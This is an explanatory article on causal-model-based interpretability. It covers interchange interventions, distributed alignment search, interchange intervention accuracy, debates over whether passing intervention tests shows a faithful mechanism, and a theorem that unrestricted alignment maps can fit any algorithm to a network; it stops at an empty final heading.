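# Causal-Model-Based Interpretability: When a Good Fit Is Not a Faithful Mechanism

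## Causal models, interchange interventions and alignment maps

Neural networks compute their answers through layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Someone with a copy of a network can read all of these numbers and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability looks for explanations inside the network. In one of its central methods, a researcher guesses how the network solves a task and writes the guess down as a small procedure with steps a person can follow. The researcher then alters some of the network's internal numbers and checks whether the output changes as the procedure predicts.

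If a network passes the check, researchers commonly conclude that it carries out the procedure. They disagree about how far the check supports that conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about the details of the check. The check is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025) offers this theory as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability.

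### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called its hidden state h. For a layer of n neurons, h is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is a vector p of length 1 in that space, and the dot product pᵀh (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how far h extends along p. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. If k perpendicular directions form the columns of a matrix P, then PPᵀh is the part of h inside their subspace, and the remainder, h − PPᵀh, is perpendicular to it.

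A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its parents, the variables it depends on. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines this as replacing the variable's rule with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable model in which X is a digit, 0 by default, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, but setting Y to true leaves X at 0 because X does not depend on Y.

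A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons and whose rules come from its weights. The researcher's small procedure, called "the algorithm" from here on, is also a causal model. The question is when the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network.

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, and the correct output is

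y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)).

The output is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, L = (x1 = x2) for the left pair and R = (x3 = x4) for the right pair, and then checks whether L = R.

### One swap, in the algorithm and in the network

The base is the input on which the model runs, here (A, A, B, C). Its left pair matches and its right pair does not, so L is true, R is false and the output is false. The source is a second input that supplies a replacement value, here (D, E, F, F). Its left pair does not match, so its L is false.

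In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on the base input but set L to its value on the source input. L becomes false, R keeps its base value of false, and the output becomes true.

The source's output is false because only its right pair matches. Both inputs therefore give false when run normally, and the output is true only when L comes from one input and R from the other. This makes the two inputs a useful test, since replacing the network's entire state at a layer with its value on the source would only reproduce the source's output, false.

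To make the matching change in the network, the researcher first has to guess where L is, say in some part of the first layer's hidden state. The researcher runs the network on (D, E, F, F) and records that part, then runs it on (A, A, B, C) up to the same layer, overwrites that part with the recorded numbers and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the network now outputs true, it agrees with the algorithm. If it outputs false, something in the hypothesis is wrong, but the researcher cannot tell from one failure whether the fault lies with the algorithm or with the guess about where L is.

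Many researchers call this operation activation patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose treating the two names as synonyms, but note that other writers also use "patching" for cruder interventions, such as setting neurons to zero.

### Constructive abstraction

One successful swap proves little, so the theory requires agreement across a family of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2019) explicitly defined the central notion, constructive abstraction, for probabilistic causal models in general rather than for neural networks in particular.

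The definition begins by sorting the network's neurons into groups that do not overlap. Each variable of the algorithm receives one group, and a further group may hold the neurons that match nothing. For each variable there is also a translation, which maps the numbers in its group to a value of the variable. Write τ for all these translations together. The algorithm A is a constructive abstraction of the network N when, for every input x and every network intervention i that τ can translate,

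τ(N after i, run on x) = (A after τ(i), run on τ(x)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such sorting and translation amounts to three simpler operations. The first drops the neurons that correspond to nothing in the causal model. The second merges each remaining group into a single variable. The third merges values, so that all the activation patterns a matching left pair can produce become "L is true".

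They also built a small network by hand for which the relation holds exactly. It solves hierarchical equality for three shapes, and they assign four of the eight neurons in its first hidden layer to L and the other four to R. With three shapes in four positions, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm match in every case.

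The translations for L and R in that example come from the inputs that produce each pattern of neuron values, not from inspecting the neurons. A pattern in L's four neurons translates to "false" if some input with an unequal left pair produces it. A pattern that no input produces has no translation, so the test excludes interventions that would create one. If two inputs produce the same pattern in L's neurons but differ in their value of L, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails.

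### Alignment maps

Early work on neural networks also assumed separate groups of neurons and looked for the right groups by trying many candidates, which takes a lot of computation. More seriously, a trained network may have no such groups, because a single neuron often helps represent several concepts and a single concept is often spread over many neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty in a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees:

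h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs true if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero, which happens only when p and q are both 1. The algorithm copies p into one variable and q into another, then takes their conjunction.

Suppose we match the first variable to the first neuron, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The algorithm takes p = 1 from the source, keeps q = 1 from the base and outputs true. In the network, h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base. Their sum is 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs false. The algorithm therefore fails as an abstraction of the network under this matching, even though the network gives the correct output for every input.

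The choice of coordinates causes the failure. The hidden state's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals p, and its component along the perpendicular direction equals q. Changing the first component from its base value to its source value moves the state from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88 and the output is true, as the algorithm predicts.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map as an invertible function that converts each layer's hidden state into an equally long list of new coordinates. Because the map is invertible, no information is lost. Swaps then act on groups of these coordinates instead of groups of neurons. To perform a swap, the researcher applies the map to the base and source states, replaces the chosen base coordinates with those from the source, and applies the inverse map to recover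 ordinary activations.

Most work restricts the map to rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. The definition also allows flexible non-linear maps, but allowing them causes serious problems.

### Distributed alignment search

The right rotation is visible in the weights of the conjunction network, but not in those of a trained network. For trained networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a rotation by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrections that trains the networks. For the variable L in the equality task, DAS works as follows.

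1. The researcher picks the variable, the layer and the size k of the subspace. The search learns none of these choices, so researchers usually try several.

2. For a base b and a source s, the researcher runs the network on each and records the hidden states h_b and h_s.

3. With k perpendicular directions as the columns of P, the patched state is h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b). Inside the subspace it equals the source's state, and outside it equals the base's. This is the rotate, swap and rotate back procedure written in one line, with P standing for the columns of the inverse rotation that belong to L.

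4. The network's remaining layers run on the patched state and produce an output. The algorithm, with L taken from s, supplies the correct answer. For the base (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F) that answer is true.

5. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the network's output match the algorithm's answer over many such pairs. The weights of the network stay frozen throughout, and so does the algorithm.

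6. The researcher scores the finished P on pairs that played no part in the training.

To align L and R together, the search learns two perpendicular subspaces at once and can fill each from a different source.

The answer in step 4 concerns only the final output. Training doesn't specify how the hidden state should represent "L is true", or even require the patched coordinates to take two clearly separate values. As Sutter and colleagues point out, DAS mostly ignores how the coordinates map to L's value and relies on the output alone. P can therefore be any subspace whose replacement has the right effect on the answer.

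DAS takes its training objective from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which used interchange interventions to train a network to have the causal structure of a chosen algorithm. DAS instead keeps the network fixed and searches for coordinates in which the network already fits the algorithm.

The 2025 framework paper treats a rotation as one case of a general invertible translation between causal models, and presents activation patching, ablation, DAS and other methods as forms of causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that there is no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They introduce a stricter one, under which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to a piece of the low-level model.

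### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network will rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report a proportion. For N tested pairs of base and source, interchange intervention accuracy is

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the patch = algorithm's output after the matching swap],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they differ. When every source is identical to its base, nothing changes in the swap and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

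The conjunction network has only four inputs, so IIA can be computed over all sixteen pairs of base and source. With the first variable matched to the first neuron, fifteen pairs agree, so IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. The pair that fails is the one worked through above. With the variable matched to the rotated direction instead, IIA is 1.

In the hierarchical equality task, suppose the researcher has picked the wrong subspace, one that encodes the identity of the first object but not whether the left pair matches. Patching it in effect replaces the base's first object with the source's. The first pair in the table is the running example.

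| Base | Source | Algorithm, L swapped | Network, first object swapped | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, E, F, F) | true | true | yes |
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, D, F, G) | false | true | no |
| (A, B, C, C) | (D, D, E, F) | true | false | no |
| (A, B, C, D) | (E, F, G, G) | true | true | yes |
| (A, A, B, B) | (C, D, E, E) | false | false | yes |

Three of five pairs agree, so IIA is 0.6. The running example counts as a success even though the subspace holds the wrong information, because putting D in place of the first A makes the left pair unequal, just as setting L to false does. The two hypotheses predict different results only when the source's left pair matches, as in the second and third pairs. If half of all sources have a matching left pair and objects seldom recur between inputs, the score for this wrong subspace will be near 0.5. Guessing between two equally common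 answers would score about the same, so a score needs to be well above 0.5 to be meaningful.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the full method on a three-layer network that had learned the equality task perfectly. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, which had sixteen neurons, using eight dimensions for each of L and R. The score fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60 in any layer. They also tested two rival algorithms that solve the task equally well. One computes only L as an intermediate step, and it scored 0.90 in the same layer at the same subspace size. The other only stores the first object and computes the answer at the end, and it scored 0.52. The best argument for using IIA is that it separated these three algorithms, which task accuracy cannot do because all of them always give the right answer.

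The numbers are somewhat less reliable because they are the best of three training runs and come from the pairs on which DAS trained its rotation. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with linear maps and held-out pairs and again found a large drop by the third layer, so the scoring does not seem to explain the broad pattern.

In a control experiment in the original paper, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to frozen networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for the small networks, but in the large ones the search found directions that steered the output as an algorithm predicts, even though the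 networks had learned nothing.

### From agreement to implementation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded from the equality result that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". A second search, inside the subspace for L, gave them further support. If the subspace only stored the objects, this search should have recovered the first object's identity. It scored 0.51, so the subspace seemed to hold the relation between the objects instead.

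Their other experiment used the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, using 256 dimensions of the ninth layer for each variable.

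This time the second search succeeded. The subspace that had appeared to encode the entailment variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore described it as a "data structure" holding the two words, not as an encoding of the relation between them. The perfect score had been compatible with both descriptions, and it took a further experiment to distinguish them.

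Sutter and colleagues report that researchers usually treat an alignment map with a low training loss as sufficient evidence that the algorithm abstracts the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm and finds a subspace for each of its variables. On nearly every tested pair of inputs, swapping the contents of a subspace changes the network's output just as swapping the variable changes the algorithm's. The researcher then concludes that the network implements the algorithm, even when it runs on an ordinary input without intervention. This conclusion matters because Geiger, Wu and colleagues hope that a faithful algorithm could provide guarantees about how a model will behave.

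## What a faithful mechanism is

A researcher who concludes that a network implements an algorithm could mean any of four things:

1. The algorithm gives the same outputs as the network.
2. The algorithm predicts the results of the interventions that the researcher chose to test.
3. The algorithm gives the researcher control over the network. Acting on the parts matched to its variables brings about the outputs it predicts.
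4. The algorithm describes the steps that the network takes on an ordinary input.

A faithful mechanism is an account for which the fourth claim is true. The other three claims are easier to test, but none of them entails the fourth, as very small examples show.

### Outputs, interventions and control

In the hierarchical equality task, one algorithm computes L (whether x1 = x2) and R (whether x3 = x4), then checks whether L = R. If each input is 0 or 1, the output is true exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1, regardless of how they are paired. A circuit that compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then compares the two results, therefore gives the right answer on all sixteen input combinations. The algorithm matches all of this circuit's outputs but misdescribes its steps, because the circuit never compares x1 with x2.

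Suppose a researcher matches L to this circuit's first comparison, x1 = x3, and tests only inputs in which x2 and x3 are equal. These eight inputs give 64 pairs of base and source. The circuit agrees with the algorithm on all 64, because x1 = x3 and x1 = x2 have the same truth value when x2 = x3. In this case, testing all 256 pairs reveals the mismatch, as the IIA drops from 1 to 0.5.

We can also control a network without a correct account of its steps. The conjunction network from the previous section outputs true when h1 + h2 is above 1.8, and on its four inputs the sum is 0, 0.60, 1.28 or 1.88. Adding 1 to both neurons makes the output true on every input, and subtracting 1 from both makes it false on every input. We could write an algorithm that computes "p and q" but also has an override variable with the settings "force true", "force false" and "off". It would predict all of these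 results and give anyone using it complete control over the output. But the network only adds two numbers and compares the sum with a threshold, and has no step that checks an override.

### Accuracy about the reasoning process

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the model's reasoning, which may be the worst case. This risk is hard to avoid with causal models, since researchers propose algorithms that people can follow.

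As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the definition leaves open the hard question of what a network's reasoning process is and when two networks have the same one. They found that existing tests of faithfulness relied on unstated assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption as the field's working practice and leave its merits for later discussion. It is fairly safe to assume that models with the same reasoning should make the same predictions, so an algorithm whose decisions differ from the network's is unfaithful. But the same predictions don't imply the same reasoning, as the circuit with the changed pairing shows.

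They also argue that faithfulness should come in degrees. Any interpretation simplifies the model's reasoning, so it will depart from it somewhere, and if one counterexample were enough to reject an interpretation, every method would fail. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space. IIA is not a reliable grade of this kind, because the researcher with 64 well-behaved pairs would report a perfect score for a comparison that the circuit does not make.

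### When a state represents a property

A narrower question is whether an internal state represents a given property, such as "the left pair is equal". *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and designs a test for each.

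Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough for us to apply all three by hand. For the left pair, its first hidden layer has two neurons,

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),

and two more, h3 and h4, do the same for the right pair. With inputs of 0 and 1, both h1 and h2 are 0 if the left pair is equal, and one of them is 1 if it is not. The later layers use only the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, and the output is true when the sums are equal. The candidate for representing L is the pair (h1, h2).

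Harding tests for information by training a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the hidden state, and checking it on new inputs. Here we can write the probe down without training, because the left pair is equal exactly when h1 + h2 = 0. The two neurons also carry information about which of two unequal inputs is larger.

We test whether the network uses information about a property by removing that information, leaving other information as it was, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If we write fixed values into h1 and h2, the output can depend only on the right pair, and it is correct on exactly eight of the sixteen inputs. This intervention removes both the information about L and the information about which input is larger. But exchanging the values of h1 and h2 reverses the information about which input is larger and never changes the output,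 so the network doesn't use it. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from losing the information about L, so the network does use that information.

The input (1, 1, 0, 1), where the correct output is false, can illustrate misrepresentation. If a fault raises h1 from 0 to 1, the later layers receive the values for two unequal pairs, and the output becomes true. Setting h1 back to 0 corrects the output, which is the sign of misrepresentation that Harding looks for. So L also meets the third condition, but only in principle, because this network never makes the mistake on its own.

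The condition is harder to apply to a trained network that gets a few inputs wrong. Suppose one unequal pair produces the state that equal pairs normally produce. We could say that the network misrepresents this pair as equal, or that the state stands for "equal, or this one pair" and so represents the pair correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that an algorithm with the exception built in fits the network better. To call the case an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm with a slightly worse fit. There may be good reasons to prefer it, such as better predictions elsewhere, but they don't come from the intervention results. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

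Another difficulty for all three tests is that nobody knows how the later layers of a trained network read the hidden state. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might read it, and allows only plausible ones, such as linear probes. A theory of implementation has to make a similar choice.

### Abstraction-under-translation

Constructive abstraction sorts the neurons that a network already has into groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow an extra step before the sorting: a translation, which re-describes all of a system's variables one-to-one, as an alignment map does for a hidden state. Their account of implementation is then:

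a system N implements an algorithm A, relative to a class C of permitted translations, if some translation τ in C makes A a constructive abstraction of τ(N).

They call this relation abstraction-under-translation. DAS searches for such a relation with C limited to rotations. Since a translation is one-to-one, every intervention on the new variables corresponds to some operation on the old ones. This operation can be more complicated than setting a few neurons to chosen values, and it may replace the rules that determine several variables' values.

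If C contains only the translation that changes nothing, we can only consider groups of neurons. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if C has no limits.

### A differently wired circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with two circuits built from XNOR, a function that returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first circuit is just the equality algorithm for inputs of 0 and 1:

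L = XNOR(x1, x2), R = XNOR(x3, x4), output = XNOR(L, R).

The second circuit gives the same outputs but has different wiring:

D1 = XNOR(x1, x2), D2 = XNOR(XNOR(x1, x2), XNOR(x3, x4)), output = D2.

The formula for D2 specifies a function of the four inputs, and the circuit computes that function in a single step. A counter that checks whether the number of 1s is even would compute the same function. D1 holds the left comparison, but neither D2 nor the output depends on it. No variable in the second circuit holds the right comparison.

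Even so, a translation turns the second circuit into the first. It sets L = D1 and R = XNOR(D1, D2). Each state of the second circuit then corresponds to exactly one state of the first:

| D1 | D2 | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 1, 1). If the algorithm takes L from the source, L and R are both 0 and the output is 1. In the second circuit, the base state is D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. Copying only D1 from the source changes nothing downstream, so the output stays at 0. This swap gives the same output as the algorithm for half of the 256 pairs.

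Swapping through the translation works better. The translation turns the base state into L = 1 and R = 0, the swap changes L to 0, and the inverse translation gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. The output is now 1, which matches the algorithm's output. This procedure agrees with the algorithm on all 256 pairs, so its IIA is 1.

But the comparison of L with R takes place in the experimenter's inverse translation, not in the circuit, where the algorithm places it. To turn L and R back into D1 and D2, the inverse translation has to compute XNOR(L, R), which is the algorithm's final step. It writes the answer into D2, and the circuit copies D2 to the output.

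By the definition above, the second circuit runs the equality algorithm if C includes this translation. If C allows only linear functions, the translation is not available, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2 plus a constant gives the values of R in the table. Harding's conditions count against D1 as a representation of L. D1 carries perfect information about the left pair, but the circuit doesn't use it, since we can overwrite D1 with any value and the output stays the same.

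Geiger, Harding and Icard still hold that the information and use conditions are satisfied, because they identify the representation with operations on the circuit, such as the one that sets L to 0 for every input. That operation has to hold D1 at 0 and also replace D2's rule with one that returns 1 when x3 and x4 differ. This view is consistent, but it makes the representation much more abstract than a state inside the circuit. They acknowledge that many people will feel strongly that the second circuit does not implement the algorithm, but they think this intuition is really about what makes a good explanation.

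### The interventionist position

Their argument about implementation has roughly four steps:

1. Computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. (They note that some philosophers deny this.)
2. A causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome. It answers what-if questions and, at least in principle, makes control possible.
3. If an algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network, every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with a matching result. These counterparts are also modular, so we can change one variable and leave the others as they were.
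4. The algorithm therefore answers every what-if question that it raises about the network, and implementation requires nothing more.

They do not conclude that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation, since we usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after further training. They find it hard to see what we could demand beyond implementation if we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time.

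Their example is a child who learns the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

They argue that an algorithm can support predictions like this only if the system encodes it in "vehicles native to how the system works". A contrived translation is unlikely to meet this condition. So they too expect to need limits on C, but the limits come from what we want to explain and may differ between kinds of system and task.

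### The opposing position

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, argue that passing the intervention test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They take their definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A faithful feature accurately represents the reasoning process behind the network's prediction.
2. A feature has an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which is its effect on the output.
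3. If a candidate feature is faithful to a variable in the algorithm, changing the candidate must have the effect that the algorithm predicts.
4. Some candidates pass this test even though the network does not connect their two sides in ordinary operation. Parasite features, which join two unrelated directions, are their main case.
5. Passing the test is therefore not enough, even if the alignment map is linear or a rotation.

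The fourth step is the most open to question because it needs an account of when the two sides are unconnected, which is difficult to give for a large network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues use "unconnected" informally. They give conditions that they believe are generally sufficient for it, but no full definition.

The XNOR circuit is simple enough to avoid this difficulty. The translated variable L gets its value from D1 but affects the output through D2. D2 does not depend on D1, and only the translation connects them. By the opposing position's standard, L is not a faithful feature of the second circuit.

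### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is only about the word "implement". Sutter, Yao and colleagues themselves say, informally, that a network implements an algorithm when the two behave similarly under intervention, which is close to how Geiger, Harding and Icard use the word. Both sides can accept that the second circuit passes every swap under the translation and that nothing depends on D1. Both also accept that passing is not enough for a good explanation. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the circuit implements the algorithm.

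People disagree about which what-if questions an account has to answer. The interventionist argument covers questions we can put in the algorithm's own terms, such as what would happen if L were false and R stayed the same. But someone repairing the second circuit might ask what happens if D1 gets stuck at 0. The output never changes in that case, yet if we describe the fault simply as "L is stuck at 0", the algorithm predicts a wrong output on eight of the sixteen inputs. The translation can describe the fault correctly, but only as a change to L together with a change to R that cancels it. Setting L or R to a fixed value does not produce this pattern.

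The opposing view holds that an account that misses this gets wrong how the circuit works, whereas an interventionist thinks the omission matters only if we have a reason to care about faults of this kind.

With trained networks, both sides may often reject the same explanations, since an account with the wrong steps is likely to fail on some new input. But the XNOR circuit has only sixteen possible inputs, and the algorithm is right about all of them. Unless someone damages or modifies the circuit, an interventionist has no further predictions to test. The opposing view seems better as an account of which steps the circuit takes when nobody intervenes, because the algorithm describes a comparison between L and R that the circuit never makes.

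## Unrestricted alignment maps fit any algorithm to any network

The translation that turned one XNOR circuit into another had to rearrange only four internal states. Sutter and colleagues proved that a similar translation exists for almost any network. If we allow every invertible function as an alignment map, then for any algorithm that solves the network's task, some map makes the algorithm and the network agree on every interchange intervention, so IIA is 1 regardless of the steps the network takes.

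The result covers swaps of several variables at once and swaps whose source run already contains a swap. As in the usual tests, the network must be able to produce each replacement value from some input.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs always give two different hidden states.
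3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some hidden state makes the remaining layers give that answer without a tie. The network never has to produce this state on its own.
4. The algorithm fits the network's order of computation. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, with parents in earlier layers than their children, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
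5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same output as the algorithm on every ordinary input.

The set of possible texts is countable because each text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. The set of digital images is also countable because each pixel has finitely many possible values. A network that takes real numbers as input violates the countability assumption in theory, although a computer stores those numbers with limited precision.

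The algorithm also fits easily into the network, since proposed algorithms have a handful of steps and large networks have many layers with hundreds or thousands of neurons each. The claim assumes that the network solves the task, so "any algorithm" includes only algorithms with the same outputs as the network.

The assumption that no information is lost is the hardest to meet. Many networks set negative values to zero, which can merge different inputs into one state. In the hand-built equality network from the previous section, the left pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h1 = h2 = 0. No alignment map of that layer could fit an algorithm that copies x1 into a variable, because the layer's state is the same for both pairs.

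Sutter and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, randomly initialised transformers (the architecture behind most language models) lose no information. The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers and applies to a whole layer, across all token positions. They have no such proof for trained networks, but when they ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, no two gave the same hidden state. They repeated the test nine times with other random seeds and again found no collisions.

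In a yes-or-no task, the network can almost certainly produce every output. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using a final layer with far fewer dimensions, so there could be tokens it can never rank first. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Overall, the theorem's assumptions seem realistic enough that we can't dismiss it because of them.

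### The proof on a network with four inputs

The conjunction network computes "p and q" by checking whether h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Suppose someone proposes that it uses a different algorithm, which first computes a variable V that is true when p and q are equal, and then outputs "V and p". This algorithm gives the right answer on all four inputs, but nothing suggests that the network checks whether p and q are equal.

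To build a map that fits this algorithm, we first give each hidden state a label:

| Input (p, q) | Hidden state | V | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | true | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | false | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | false | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | true | 4 |

The map sends the state with label n to the new coordinates (n, n). We match the first coordinate to V and leave the second unmatched. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of V from the first coordinate alone.

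Now take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The base has coordinates (3, 3), and replacing the first with the source's gives (1, 3). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns for it. The algorithm takes V = true from the source and p = 1 from the base, so it outputs true. We therefore choose a hidden state whose sum is above 1.8, such as (5, 0).

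There are twelve mixed combinations like this one. The algorithm outputs true for three of them, (1, 3), (1, 4) and (4, 3), which we assign to (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0). It outputs false for the other nine, which we assign to (−1, 0) through (−9, 0). We have paired sixteen hidden states with sixteen label combinations. The complete map swaps the two members of each pair and leaves every other point of the plane where it is, so it is invertible. IIA is 1 on all sixteen combinations of base and source.

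The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. No layer loses information, so each state can have its own label. The spare coordinate carries the base's label and the values of earlier variables. Every output is reachable, so each mixed combination can be sent to a state that gives the required output. There are enough such states because a small change to a state that clearly favours one answer leaves the answer the same. Each answer therefore has uncountably many states, while countable inputs produce only countably many combinations.

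A rotation cannot fit this algorithm. The swap above and a swap with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1) both change p from 1 to 0 and keep q the same, so the difference between the source state and the base state is identical. Swapping inside a linear subspace adds a fixed part of that difference to the base, so it changes h1 + h2 by the same amount, c, both times. To match the algorithm, c would have to raise the first sum from 1.28 to above 1.8 and lower the second from 1.88 to 1.8 or less, and no value of c does both.

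The unrestricted map is also fragile. If we move the hidden state from (0, 0) to (0.001, 0), the map leaves it in place, where it has no label, so the algorithm makes no prediction for it. The perfect score covers only the sixteen swaps whose results we chose.

### Maps that a computer can learn

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with maps of increasing power. The weakest was the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, so they searched for good groups of neurons by adding one at a time. The second was the rotation used in ordinary DAS. The most powerful was a reversible network, which splits the hidden state into two halves and alternately adds to each half a learned function of the other. Subtraction undoes each step, so the network is invertible whatever functions it learns. Adding or widening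 layers makes it more powerful.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, with networks the same size as those in the original DAS experiment and random vectors as the four objects. Each map was trained on 1,280,000 swaps and tested on 10,000 new ones. The main scores are the best of ten runs.

The third-layer drop mentioned in the first section occurred only with the weaker maps. When the alignment map was a reversible network, scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, both for the algorithm that computes L and R and for the one that computes only L. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude from the drop that the network under study makes L available early and then combines it with the rest.

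The strongest maps also reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer of networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks cannot do the task, so they violate the theorem's last assumption. An algorithm that solves the task cannot fit them perfectly on every swap, because a swap between identical inputs reproduces the network's own mistakes. But randomly chosen bases and sources are hardly ever identical. On all other pairs, a powerful map can compute the right answer from the preserved input and change the hidden state to one that makes the network output it.

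The score for the algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The reversible network was probably too small to fit the full training set, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the network on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps. On the full training set, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on.

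The hidden states help explain why. In the third layer, the closest states from inputs with the same values of L and R were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in L or R. The corresponding distances between the inputs themselves were 0.085 and 0.16. The trained network still distinguishes the objects, but only by tiny differences that are hard for a map of limited size to use.

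The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Let a, b and c each be true when one of three pairs of objects matches. The network has to compute

(a and b) or (b and c),

which always has the same value as "b and (a or c)". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold "a and b" and "b and c" in chosen neurons of the second layer. With rotations, these variables fitted that layer perfectly, while the rival algorithm, with variables for b and for "a or c", scored about 0.75. With the reversible network, the difference almost vanished. They then trained other networks to use the rival algorithm. The algorithm with "a and b" now scored about 0.65 with rotations, but both algorithms scored perfectly with the reversible network. So maps that training can find in practice may hide a difference that the experimenters put there themselves.

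### Language models that cannot do the task

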